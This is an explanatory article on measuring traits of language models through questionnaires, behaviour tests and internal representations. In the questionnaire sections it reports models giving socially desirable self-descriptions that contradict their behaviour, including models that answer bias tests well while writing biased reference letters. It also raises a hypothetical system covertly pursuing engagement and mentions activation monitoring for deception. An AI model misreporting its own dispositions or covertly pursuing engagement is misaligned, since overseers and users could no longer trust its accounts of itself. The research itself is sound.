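# Measuring the traits of language models from their internal representations instead of their own reports

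## What it means to measure a trait inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and users often describe them as they would a colleague, as warm, blunt, cautious or eager to please. Researchers have tried to measure such traits, usually by giving the model a personality questionnaire written for humans and scoring its answers. Some researchers have doubts about what those answers reflect, so they instead study the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

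A model's internal numbers can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, a model may accurately explain what cruelty is and identify the villain of a scene from the dialogue alone, yet never treat anyone cruelly in thousands of conversations. Each of these abilities and habits probably has some counterpart in the model's internal numbers, so researchers who find "cruelty" inside a model still have to work out exactly what they have found.

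### From text to vectors

A model first cuts text into tokens. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, defines tokens as words, parts of words or symbols. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's task as predicting which tokens are likely to come next, given the tokens so far, if the text came from the same pool as the public text of the internet. The model outputs a probability for every token it could add. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds.

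A language model turns its input into a prediction through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each token starts out as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer revises every token's vector, mixing in information from the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, and it changes with every text. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine what each layer does and stay fixed while the model runs.

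Hidden states also change with context. In "Hearing the baby laugh, she smiled" and "Hearing the dog whimper, she smiled", the last word is the same token, but its hidden states differ because the words before it differ. A hidden state might therefore carry information about something like cruelty, which no single word contains.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a model in which each hidden state is a list of 3,584 numbers. Nobody assigned meanings to the positions in this list, and a single position seldom matches anything a person could name. Researchers instead look for a direction, a particular mixture of positions along which some property of the text rises or falls. The field's working assumption is that such directions exist for high-level concepts (the "linear representation hypothesis"), and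 each new concept is another test of it.

Comparing whole texts requires a single vector for each text, called an embedding. It can come from a separate embedding model, built to place texts of similar meaning close together, or from averaging a model's hidden states over all tokens at one layer. Averaging is convenient, but ten mild sentences can dilute a vicious one. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, also points out that layers mix spelling, grammar and meaning in different proportions, so anyone who measures meaning at one layer should explain why they chose it.

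### Two ways to compare vectors

Most of the methods use two small calculations, and both begin with the dot product, which multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results. For a = (4, 3) and d = (3, 4), the dot product is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. The length of a vector, written ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here both vectors have length 5.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

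cos(a, d) = (a · d) / (‖a‖ ‖d‖)

It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite ones. Length plays no part in it. Projection divides by the length of d only:

projection of a on d = (a · d) / ‖d‖

The result is the distance that a reaches along the direction d, so a longer vector can score higher. Suppose d is a direction for cruelty, which researchers can obtain by contrasting cruel texts with kind ones, and three passages have these invented two-dimensional embeddings:

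| Passage | Embedding | Cosine similarity with d | Projection on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A villain's threat | (4, 3) | 24 / 25 = 0.96 | 24 / 5 = 4.8 |
| A second threat | (8, 6) | 48 / 50 = 0.96 | 48 / 5 = 9.6 |
| A recipe | (4, −3) | 0 / 25 = 0 | 0 / 5 = 0 |

The two threats are equally cruel when measured by cosine similarity, but the second is twice as cruel when measured by projection. Projection is the better measure if the length of an embedding reflects the intensity of the cruelty rather than something irrelevant, which the calculation alone can't show. Plisiecki lists word frequency, capital letters and punctuation among the things that can dominate the geometry of embedding spaces.

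Cosine similarity can mislead when hidden states share a large common component, which in real models often makes them all point roughly the same way. In the table, the first threat and the recipe have a cosine similarity of 0.28. Adding 20 to the first number of both embeddings, to imitate a shared component, raises the similarity to 0.97, although the difference between the embeddings is unchanged. A common remedy is to subtract the average vector before comparing. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) does this with the vectors of several hundred characters before looking for the main ways in which the characters vary. A shared component affects projections less, because every passage in the example gains the same 12 points and the ranking stays the same. But since it can shift every score, zero on such a scale has no natural meaning. A projection can show that one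 text lies further towards cruelty than another, but deciding whether either one is cruel requires an outside reference.

### Concept, expressed trait and disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. The standard example in philosophy is fragility. A glass that never leaves its shelf is still fragile, because it would break if it fell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that no actual behaviour seems necessary for an object to have its dispositions. Likewise, a model that would torment a user who begged for help is disposed to cruelty, even if no user has ever begged. A long record of decent conversations is evidence that a model lacks this disposition, but it doesn't prove it.

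An older version of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes a disposition from its ground. A vase, for example, is fragile because of its irregular atomic structure. Internal measurement is appealing largely because, if researchers could find the ground of a model's disposition in its hidden states, they could detect the disposition before the model acted on it. But atomic structure is informative about fragility only because somebody has already established which structures break, and researchers would likewise have to establish which hidden states lead to which behavior.

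Researchers who study models require more of a trait than a tendency. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) accept a profile as a description of a model only if it reappears when the items, the framing or the task change. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) require that a trait recur across tasks and also distinguish one AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) from another. Requiring a trait to distinguish agents is useful for statistics but doubtful as a definition. If every model refused to be cruel, each would still have that disposition, but a method that relies on differences between models could not detect it.

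A trait concept, by contrast, is the model's representation of what the trait is. A well-formed concept of cruelty is not evidence that a model is cruel, because a model needs the concept to define the word, translate it or condemn a cruel act. Judges and torturers both have this concept, and a kind assistant arguably needs an especially good one, since it has to tell cruelty from frankness to avoid being cruel in delicate situations.

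An expressed trait belongs to a particular text or character. When a model processes a villain's lines and its hidden states move along the cruelty direction, the movement reflects the lines. It may give only partial information about the villain, because fiction often separates how people talk from who they are. Geng and colleagues distinguish a character's speech persona from the deeper disposition revealed by consequential choices. A soft-spoken poisoner, for example, has a gentle speech persona but a cruel disposition. They also compare their results with human ratings of fictional characters, which they treat as measures of shared impressions and not of anyone's "true" disposition.

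The same direction may respond when a model explains cruelty, when it processes a villain's speech and when it is about to produce something cruel itself, so a high projection cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers get better evidence by holding the topic fixed while varying the conduct, or by altering the hidden states, which is called steering, and observing how the output changes. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) counts an internal representation as the "person" only if trait-relevant expressions activate it and if intervening on it shifts the model's responses in line with the trait while keeping them coherent. It separately defines the situation as a concrete scenario and behaviour as what changes in broader social tasks.

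### Whose trait is it?

Suppose a user asks a chat model to write a torturer's part in a thriller, and the model's hidden states move far along the cruelty direction as it writes the lines. It is unclear what the cruelty is a trait of.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a simulator and the characters it produces to simulations. On their account, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals but the simulator has none, and provoking a chatbot into abuse does not expose its real nature. If the model played a torturer, the cruelty would belong only to that character. The network still has dispositions in a weaker sense, since it reliably produces certain text after certain prompts, but these make it ready to portray almost anyone.

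Commercial models are a harder case because developers train them further to portray one particular character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this later training selects and refines an "Assistant" from the many characters a network has learned to simulate, and that the Assistant's traits explain much of how the product behaves. They leave open how much. The possibilities they describe range from a network that has its own aims and only acts the Assistant to a network that has no aims at all. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to display. If training rewarded that mechanism for keeping users engaged, the system as a whole could pursue engagement even though no character in it had that goal. Even a complete personality profile of the Assistant would then fail to reveal the system's pursuit of engagement.

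Researchers can specify the conditions under which they measure a trait. Lu and colleagues elicit the default assistant by asking a model questions with no instructions, or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". They elicit other characters by telling the model to play a role and then asking the same questions. The default assistant is therefore one of many characters the model can play, and it may not persist through a long or strange conversation.

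Philosophers have proposed other candidates for the thing that has the trait. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the partner in a conversation is a virtual entity tied to that conversation's thread, distinct from both the abstract model and the hardware. Keeling and Street (2026) describe characters that at least appear to have stable dispositions, and discuss whether these characters have minds or are only projections of the user. Researchers can measure a behavioral tendency without settling that question, but they need to know which thing has the tendency. This is a particular problem for questionnaires, because their items use "I" or "you". Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, list five things a model's "I" could refer to (its weights, the running process, the family of models it comes from, its goals, its preferences)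 and see no natural boundary that would single one out.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists faced the problem of measuring things they cannot see long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Their most widely used set of traits is the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation, with cruelty at the low end) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). Geng and colleagues trace its history to a 1936 inventory of about 18,000 English trait terms. Over the next half-century, psychologists condensed that inventory with factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. The five dimensions summarise how people differ from one another, and it is not yet known whether models differ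 along the same dimensions. Studies of people across languages also support a set of six.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. Lin distinguishes three forms. Test-retest reliability compares results from the same test on two occasions, parallel-forms reliability compares results from different wordings of it, and internal consistency is the agreement among the items of one scale. Low reliability limits prediction, because a measure's correlation with any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore correlate with a criterion at no more than √0.40, or about 0.63.

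Repeatability, the first of these forms, shows very little about internal readings, because the same text run through the same weights gives practically the same hidden states every time. More demanding tests reword the passage, define the direction from a different set of texts, or perhaps read from a neighbouring layer, none of which should matter to the result.

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Lin treats it as an argument for one interpretation of a score, supported by several kinds of evidence, three of which matter most for model traits. A cruelty score should agree with other measures of cruelty. It should also be distinguishable from measures of other traits, which is difficult because a direction that tracks unpleasantness in general would also give high scores to gloomy or lazy characters. And if the score is meant to measure a disposition,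 it should predict what the model does in situations that were not used to build the measure. Lin also cites a stricter, causal standard, which requires that the attribute exist in the system and that changes in it produce the changes in the score. For an anxiety scale given to a language model, it is already disputed whether the attribute exists.

A measure can pass every test of reliability and still not measure what it is meant to. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading each time but gives almost no information about the water. Questionnaires have a similar problem with response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. Meyer and colleagues illustrate it with "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Someone with a habit of agreeing would agree with both, though they describe opposite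 tendencies. On a scale made up only of items like the first, that habit would look like a stable, anxious personality.

Internal measures can go wrong in the same way. A direction meant to measure cruelty might instead track violent vocabulary. It would consistently score a surgeon's notes high and a polite blackmail letter low. It might still separate most villains from most heroes, because villains use more violent words. Vectors that predict well can therefore be poor scientific instruments, a problem Plisiecki calls the "prediction-measurement gap."

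The evidence a score needs depends on the claim it is used to support. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) requires relatively little evidence when a model is used as a tool. To rate the cruelty expressed in a set of letters, for instance, a model may only need to be accurate when compared with human judges. A claim that the model itself has a trait requires the full set, including evidence that the score stays reliable when the wording changes, agrees with related measures and can be distinguished from unrelated ones.

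### Three routes to a score, and the access they need

The simplest way to get a trait score is to give the model a questionnaire or an interview. This only requires sending text to the model and receiving text back, so it works for every commercial chatbot. The result is a self-report, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) warns that the dispositions a model claims to have may not carry over to its behaviour.

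Observing what a model does takes more work than asking it about itself, but hardly any more access. Researchers can set up situations in which both a cruel and a kind response are possible, or collect records of agents doing ordinary jobs, as Zhao and colleagues do. They can also have a second model rate the first model's conduct, which is like asking a person's acquaintances about them. Behaviour is the closest evidence for a disposition, but it covers only the situations someone thought to try, and it leaves the cause unknown. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) makes this point about differences in caution between models. Training data, architecture or later training could each be responsible, and behavioural data alone cannot distinguish between them. The paper concludes that the field also needs open models and audits of model internals.

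Reading a model's internal vectors requires access to its weights. An ordinary chat service returns only text, so outside researchers work with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lu and colleagues use three: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The developer of a closed model can take the same readings. Marks and colleagues mention that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, monitors its models' activations for traits such as deception in audits before release. Outside researchers cannot repeat such an audit unless the company gives them access.

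Researchers who lack access to a closed model's weights can partly work around this by running text the model has written through an embedding model or an open-weight model and measuring the resulting vectors. But those vectors belong to the second model, and the score describes the trait expressed in the text. If the closed model wrote a torturer's lines for a thriller, the lines will score as cruel regardless of how the model tends to treat its users.

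## What questionnaire scores of language models measure

A questionnaire score describes a language model's disposition only if that disposition causes its answers. Researchers have found other causes that often explain the answers better, even though the scores look comparable with human ones.

### Giving a model a questionnaire

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party". The respondent rates each one, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). To test a language model, researchers put an item, an instruction and the rating scale into a prompt. They either let the model write a number or compare the probabilities it gives to each number on the scale. They usually present every item in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

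In a well-designed scale, agreeing with some items indicates less of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse item. With answers from 1 to 5, researchers subtract each answer to a reverse item from 6 before averaging, so that high numbers always mean high neuroticism. A worrier who answers 4 and 2 gets (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. A respondent who agrees with everything and answers 4 and 4 gets (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, the middle of the scale.

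### The case for the scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) argued in detail in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* that some of these scores are sound. Nature Machine Intelligence published the paper in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five inventories, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related characteristics. Psychologists calculate reliability from differences among many respondents, but a model is only one respondent. The researchers therefore put one of 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") before each item and varied the wording around the item, which gave 1,250 sets of answers per model.

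Serapio-García and colleagues accepted a model's scores as valid only if the scores passed every check. The items of a scale had to agree with one another. The scales of the long inventory had to correlate more strongly with their counterparts in the short one than with the other scales, by at least 0.40 on average. Those scales also had to relate to the 11 other tests at least as strongly as human scores do. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions did better. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) counts 8 of the 18 models as having high reliability and validity. Serapio-García and colleagues could also set a trait to any of nine levels by putting adjectives in the prompt, and the change showed in social media posts that the models wrote.

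This is good evidence that some models can answer consistently in character. But the statistics describe how one model's answers vary when the prompt describes different people. A model might pass the checks just by knowing which statements a sociable person would endorse, whatever its own disposition. To find out whether questionnaires capture differences between models, researchers have to treat each model as one respondent.

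### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues did this with 56 models, to which they assigned no persona. They compared the answers with those of 20,993 people who had taken the same 300-item inventory. Their method relies on the reverse items. They assume that a respondent's answer x to an item has this form:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the rating scale (3 on a five-point scale), and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The number k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The response bias b shifts every answer in the same direction, and ε is noise.

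Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The respondent's mean answers to the forward items (F) and the reverse items (R), before any subtraction from 6, are then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

A higher trait level raises F and lowers R, while a higher bias raises both. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together across respondents. The constant 2m has no effect on it, so

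Cov(F, R) = Cov(b + θ, b − θ) = Var(b) − Cov(b, θ) + Cov(θ, b) − Var(θ) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

The two middle terms cancel, so a negative covariance means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias.

Consider two invented models. Model A is slightly neurotic and tends to agree, while model B is slightly calm and tends to disagree.

| Model | Trait θ | Bias b | F | R | Neuroticism score from forward items (F) | Neuroticism score from reverse items (6 − R) |
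|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | +1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The biases are each 1 point from their average, so their variance is 1. The trait levels are each 0.5 from theirs, so their variance is 0.25. For each model, F and R differ from their averages in the same direction, F by 1.5 and R by 0.5, so their covariance is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The formula gives the same value, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

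The table also shows how bias can distort scores. A real difference of one point in neuroticism appears as three points on the forward items, while on the reverse items B wrongly appears more neurotic than A. Combining the two sets of items corrects both errors, since 3 + (F − R)/2 gives the true trait levels of 3.5 and 2.5.

The correlation between F and R ranged from −.69 (agreeableness) to −.82 (neuroticism) among the 20,993 people, and from +.61 (agreeableness) to +.81 (extraversion) among the 56 models. If trait and bias are unrelated across respondents, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is this correlation. Under that assumption, bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people.

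Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them (+.55 to +.74). Among the 46 open models, which have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, larger models were barely less biased. The ten proprietary models, which the researchers tested in spring 2026, were less biased. Their bias matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the typical person's on openness and extraversion. Some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so eagerness to please does not fully explain the bias.

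These percentages describe the raw answers, and the usual scoring removes most of the bias from this inventory. For example, its neuroticism scale has 33 forward and 27 reverse items, so the formula gives a final score of θ + 0.1b. The paper's title, which calls profiles "largely a measurement artifact", is therefore too strong for balanced scales. But little remains in those scales' scores once the bias is removed, because the models cluster near the midpoint of every trait. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, found something similar in 244 models, where differences between models made up only 3% of the variation in Big Five scores.

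Scales with few reverse items are more misleading. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking and examined how well each measure's items agreed with one another. In models, the proportion of reverse items predicted this agreement almost perfectly (r = −.95, against −.41 in people). Measures with almost no reverse items had a Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, of .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. The agreement disappeared on balanced measures. The same happened when models chose between lotteries, since a model can favour option B whatever it pays. A model may thus get a high reliability figure only because it keeps choosing the same end of the scale.

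### Comparing self-reports with behaviour

Even an unbiased score would be of little use if it didn't predict what a model does. The studies below use only the model's outputs to look for a gap between scores and behavior, while steering experiments look for it by changing the model's internal representations.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-control, then set them tasks from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations, the accuracy of the model's confidence in its answers, and whether it changed its view of a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. They took the expected links between questionnaire scores and task results from research on people, for example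 that self-control goes with less risk-taking. They ran each test 27 times per model, varying the prompts and settings.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model reached 82% and was the only one clearly above chance. The test is harsh in two respects. It doesn't count consistent links between a model's traits and its behaviour if they differ from the human pattern. For each individual model, it also depends on variation between runs, and a very stable trait would vary little.

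A second experiment avoids both problems. The researchers told models to be agreeable and tested which measurements predicted whether a model had received this instruction. Self-reported agreeableness predicted it well (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but giving in to a user's opinion did not (0.03). This can be true even though the social media posts that models wrote for Serapio-García and colleagues did change with the prompt, because a post gives a model an obvious opportunity to play its assigned character and a moral dilemma does not.

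Human inventories might fail because models do not differ in the ways people do. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 new items about chatbot behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis produced five dimensions (responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity), which did not match the Big Five. Each dimension had an internal consistency of at least .93, and the same dimensions appeared in both halves of the data.

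Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests. Three language models rated all of them on the same dimensions, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The two sets of ratings correlated at .51 on average, so the replies contained visible differences between models. But self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Verbosity was a partial exception, at .40. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Noise in the human ratings would have limited even a perfect questionnaire to correlations between .55 and .78, still far above the .09 that Contreras found.

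Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings by language models but at only .18 with ratings by people. The difference is barely significant (p = .04). If it is real, the same picture of a good assistant shapes both language models' self-reports and their ratings of others, and researchers who used only AI judges would mistake the resulting correlation for validity.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured eight open-weight models by the probabilities that the models assigned to ready-made replies to real requests, so they needed no judges of the models' output. They used 104 requests, such as questions to a chatbot or an advice column, with five replies each. Ratings from 681 people had already linked many of these replies to particular traits or values. A model scores high on agreeableness if it assigns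 high probability to the agreeable replies.

Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's five traits in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of .77. The order based on reply probabilities agreed much less with the questionnaires, with correlations of .26 for the longer one and .11 for the shorter. Ranking only five traits is a crude comparison, but ten personal values showed the same pattern, with correlations of .74 between questionnaires and about .3 between questionnaires and replies. The human raters' questionnaire profiles, by contrast, did predict which replies they found close to their own thinking. The models did not write the replies, so free conversation could give a different result.

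### Recognising the trait and choosing the good answer

Song and colleagues suggest that questionnaire answers are often orderly, even if they do not reflect behaviour, because models recognise what an item is about. When asked whether an item measured a given trait or value, models were usually right about questionnaire items but close to chance on the realistic replies. On an accuracy score from 0 to 1, they averaged .69 to .83 on the questionnaires and .09 on the replies.

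The researchers then rewrote the items to hide their purpose. "Is talkative", for instance, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers to the original Big Five questionnaire, and 24% in the rewritten version. The effect on a questionnaire about values was smaller and could be due to chance. At least for the Big Five, then, part of the order comes from the trait concept, because the model associates "talkative" with "outgoing" and rates them alike.

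A model that recognises the trait may also recognise which answer looks good. Reverse items do not correct for this, because a model that answers so as to appear calm, or that training has pushed towards calm-sounding answers, will reject "I worry about things" and endorse "I keep my cool", as a calm respondent would. The formula of Meyer and colleagues includes this tendency in θ.

Socially desirable answering does appear to be widespread. Zierahn and colleagues found that the training that turns models into assistants shifted their Big Five scores towards desirable traits. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension explained 47% of the differences in their scores. It ran from models readier to claim an inner life to models readier to give desirable answers.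 This interpretation is partial, since six properties of the items, including their desirability and their relevance to an inner life, explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly items related to the dimension.

An assistant that calls itself considerate may well be right, since developers train assistants to be considerate. But Jung and colleagues found cases where socially desirable answers mislead. They gave 17 models standard tests of sexism and racism, with items such as "Women are too easily offended", and compared the scores with reference letters and housing recommendations that the models produced. The models with the least sexist and racist answers tended to show more bias in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women emphasized warmth and generosity, which can count against a candidate for a managerial job. Scores on the sexism and racism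 tests correlated with each other (.47), as they do in people. This suggests that agreement between two questionnaires is weak evidence that they measure the attitudes when both invite the same flattering answers. Still, the researchers used only one task per attitude, and praising a woman's warmth in a letter is much milder than the hostility in some of the test items.

One remedy is to make respondents choose between statements that sound equally good, such as "I finish what I start" and "I make friends easily". Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a Big Five questionnaire of 30 such pairs in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. Two language models rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and the statements in each final pair differed by at most 0.18.

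If researchers scored such a questionnaire by counting how often a respondent chose each trait's statements, every respondent's scores would add up to the same total, so nobody could score high on every trait. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model in which each statement's appeal depends on the respondent's trait level, and the choice depends on the difference in appeal between the two statements. The model estimates trait levels from all 30 choices, and researchers can compare these estimates across respondents.

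They tested the pairs on nine models, each of which played 50 invented people with known traits. Every persona answered once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The instruction shifted the scores significantly in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary ratings of the same 60 statements, but in only 4 with the pairs. The traits estimated from the pairs matched the intended ones less well, although the correlation usually stayed above .50. Part of this loss of accuracy may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

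The result shows that matched pairs make faking harder for a model told to fake. It doesn't show how much the default assistant describes itself too favourably without such instructions. The researchers also didn't compare the forced-choice scores with behaviour, so a score that is hard to fake could still predict the model's behaviour poorly.

### Individuality without the bias

It would be wrong to conclude from all this that models have no stable differences. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences that remain after the removal of response bias. (Wulff also worked on the study of 56 models.) They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, moral or concrete a word is. Each model rated each word five times, which produced 74.9 million ratings. They divided every rating y into parts:

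y = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

The overall average is μ, and τ is how far above or below μ the models rate this word on average. The model's bias, β, is its tendency to rate every word high or low. The noise, ε, is the variation between repetitions. The remaining term, ι, is the model's consistent reaction to this particular word. Suppose models give "thunder" an average of 6 for excitement. A model that rates all words one point too high should give it 7. If it gives 9 every time, the extra two points are ι.

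On average, ι accounted for 16.9% of the variation, ranging from 4.8% (how pleasant a word is) to 34.0% (whether it seems masculine or feminine). A model's peculiarities on one scale were also 1.7 to 3.4 times easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from other models' peculiarities. So each model has a recognisable pattern of judgment that neither bias nor noise can explain.

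This is compatible with the findings on questionnaires. A questionnaire adds up a few dozen answers, so a shift common to all of them can outweigh all other differences, whereas with the word ratings researchers can estimate that shift and subtract it. But a rating of the word "thunder" is some evidence of how a model represents thunder, and perhaps very little evidence of how it treats users. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the patterns predict behaviour. Until someone tests this, the patterns are better evidence of differences in concepts than of differences in disposition.

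### What a better measure must achieve

Researchers can separate a trait from a distortion only if the two would lead to different answers. To rule out response bias, a questionnaire needs equal numbers of forward and reverse items. Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the rating scale for half of the items, which would be easier than rewriting them, but they did not try this. To rule out flattering answers, the questionnaire needs answer options that are equally attractive. A questionnaire with all these features could still measure only how well-behaved a model says it is, so its scores would also have to predict behavior that people, and not only other models, have judged.

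Some researchers present scenarios instead of asking models to describe themselves. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) wrote situations from police work with six reasonable responses, each reflecting a different trait. The scores were stable over repeated runs and related to performance on separate tests of truthfulness and emotional understanding. However, the models were playing invented police officers, and most of the results come from one small model, so the scores describe traits expressed in that role more than the traits of the default assistant. Scenarios also don't guarantee better answers. Contreras measured the same tendencies with both scenario items and ordinary ones, and the 25 models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (an average correlation of −.07).

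Measuring traits from hidden states avoids the rating scale, the most direct source of response bias, but the other difficulties remain. The hidden states for "I keep my cool" might reflect the concept of calmness or the fact that the statement is flattering, and neither would show that the model stays calm with an abusive user. An internal measure would have to distinguish a disposition to stay calm from both of these, and predict behaviour in new situations better than the model's own answers do.

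## Reading attitudes from distances between embedded texts

In the oldest internal method, researchers measure distances between embedded texts instead of asking the model questions. They embed reference texts whose attitude is obvious, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, and a target, such as the names of insects. If the target lies closer to the unpleasant words, they read this as a negative attitude towards insects. But texts can lie close together for many reasons, most of which have little to do with attitudes.

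### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure attitudes that people may not want to admit. People sort words with two keys, and they usually sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapts the test to word vectors by replacing reaction times with cosine similarities. The paper uses GloVe vectors, which were computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. Each word has the same vector of 300 numbers in every sentence.

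The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For a single target word w, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

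Suppose that A contains only "pleasant", with the invented vector (1, 0), and B contains only "unpleasant", with the vector (0, 1). X consists of two flowers and Y of two insects:

| Word w | Vector | Similarity to "pleasant" | Similarity to "unpleasant" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Daisy | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Moth | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
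| Wasp | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The flowers average 0.44 and the insects −0.44. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.50, so d = 0.88 / 0.50, or about 1.76. The maximum d is 2, which occurs when all flowers share one value and all insects share another, because the standard deviation is then half the difference between the two averages.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, researchers divide the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original. Four words allow six divisions, and only the original one gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/6, which is far too high to rule out chance. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 divisions, so the p-value can be much smaller.

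For real flowers and insects, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.50. Women's names lay closer to family words and men's names to career words, with an effect size of 1.81. People who took the Implicit Association Test on the same topic showed an effect size of 0.72, but the two figures are not comparable because, as Caliskan and colleagues point out, the "subjects" of their test are words. The 1.81 measures how cleanly the two lists of names separate, not how strong anyone's prejudice is.

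The effect size also does not measure how large the differences in similarity are. If every s in the table were a hundred times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.76. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect may come merely from how word vectors are distributed in the space, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

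Later researchers adapted the test to vectors that depend on context. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) lists several of these adaptations, but notes that cosine similarity is less reliable for such vectors because they tend to point in similar directions. The original word lists, first used with GloVe, are still in use, and *RPAM* (2026) uses all ten to evaluate a newer measure of association.

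### A moral direction in sentence embeddings

A table with one vector per word has no separate entries for "kill time" and "kill people", so Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) worked with whole sentences in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They used BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words and does not hold conversations, with an added component that turns its hidden states into one embedding per sentence.

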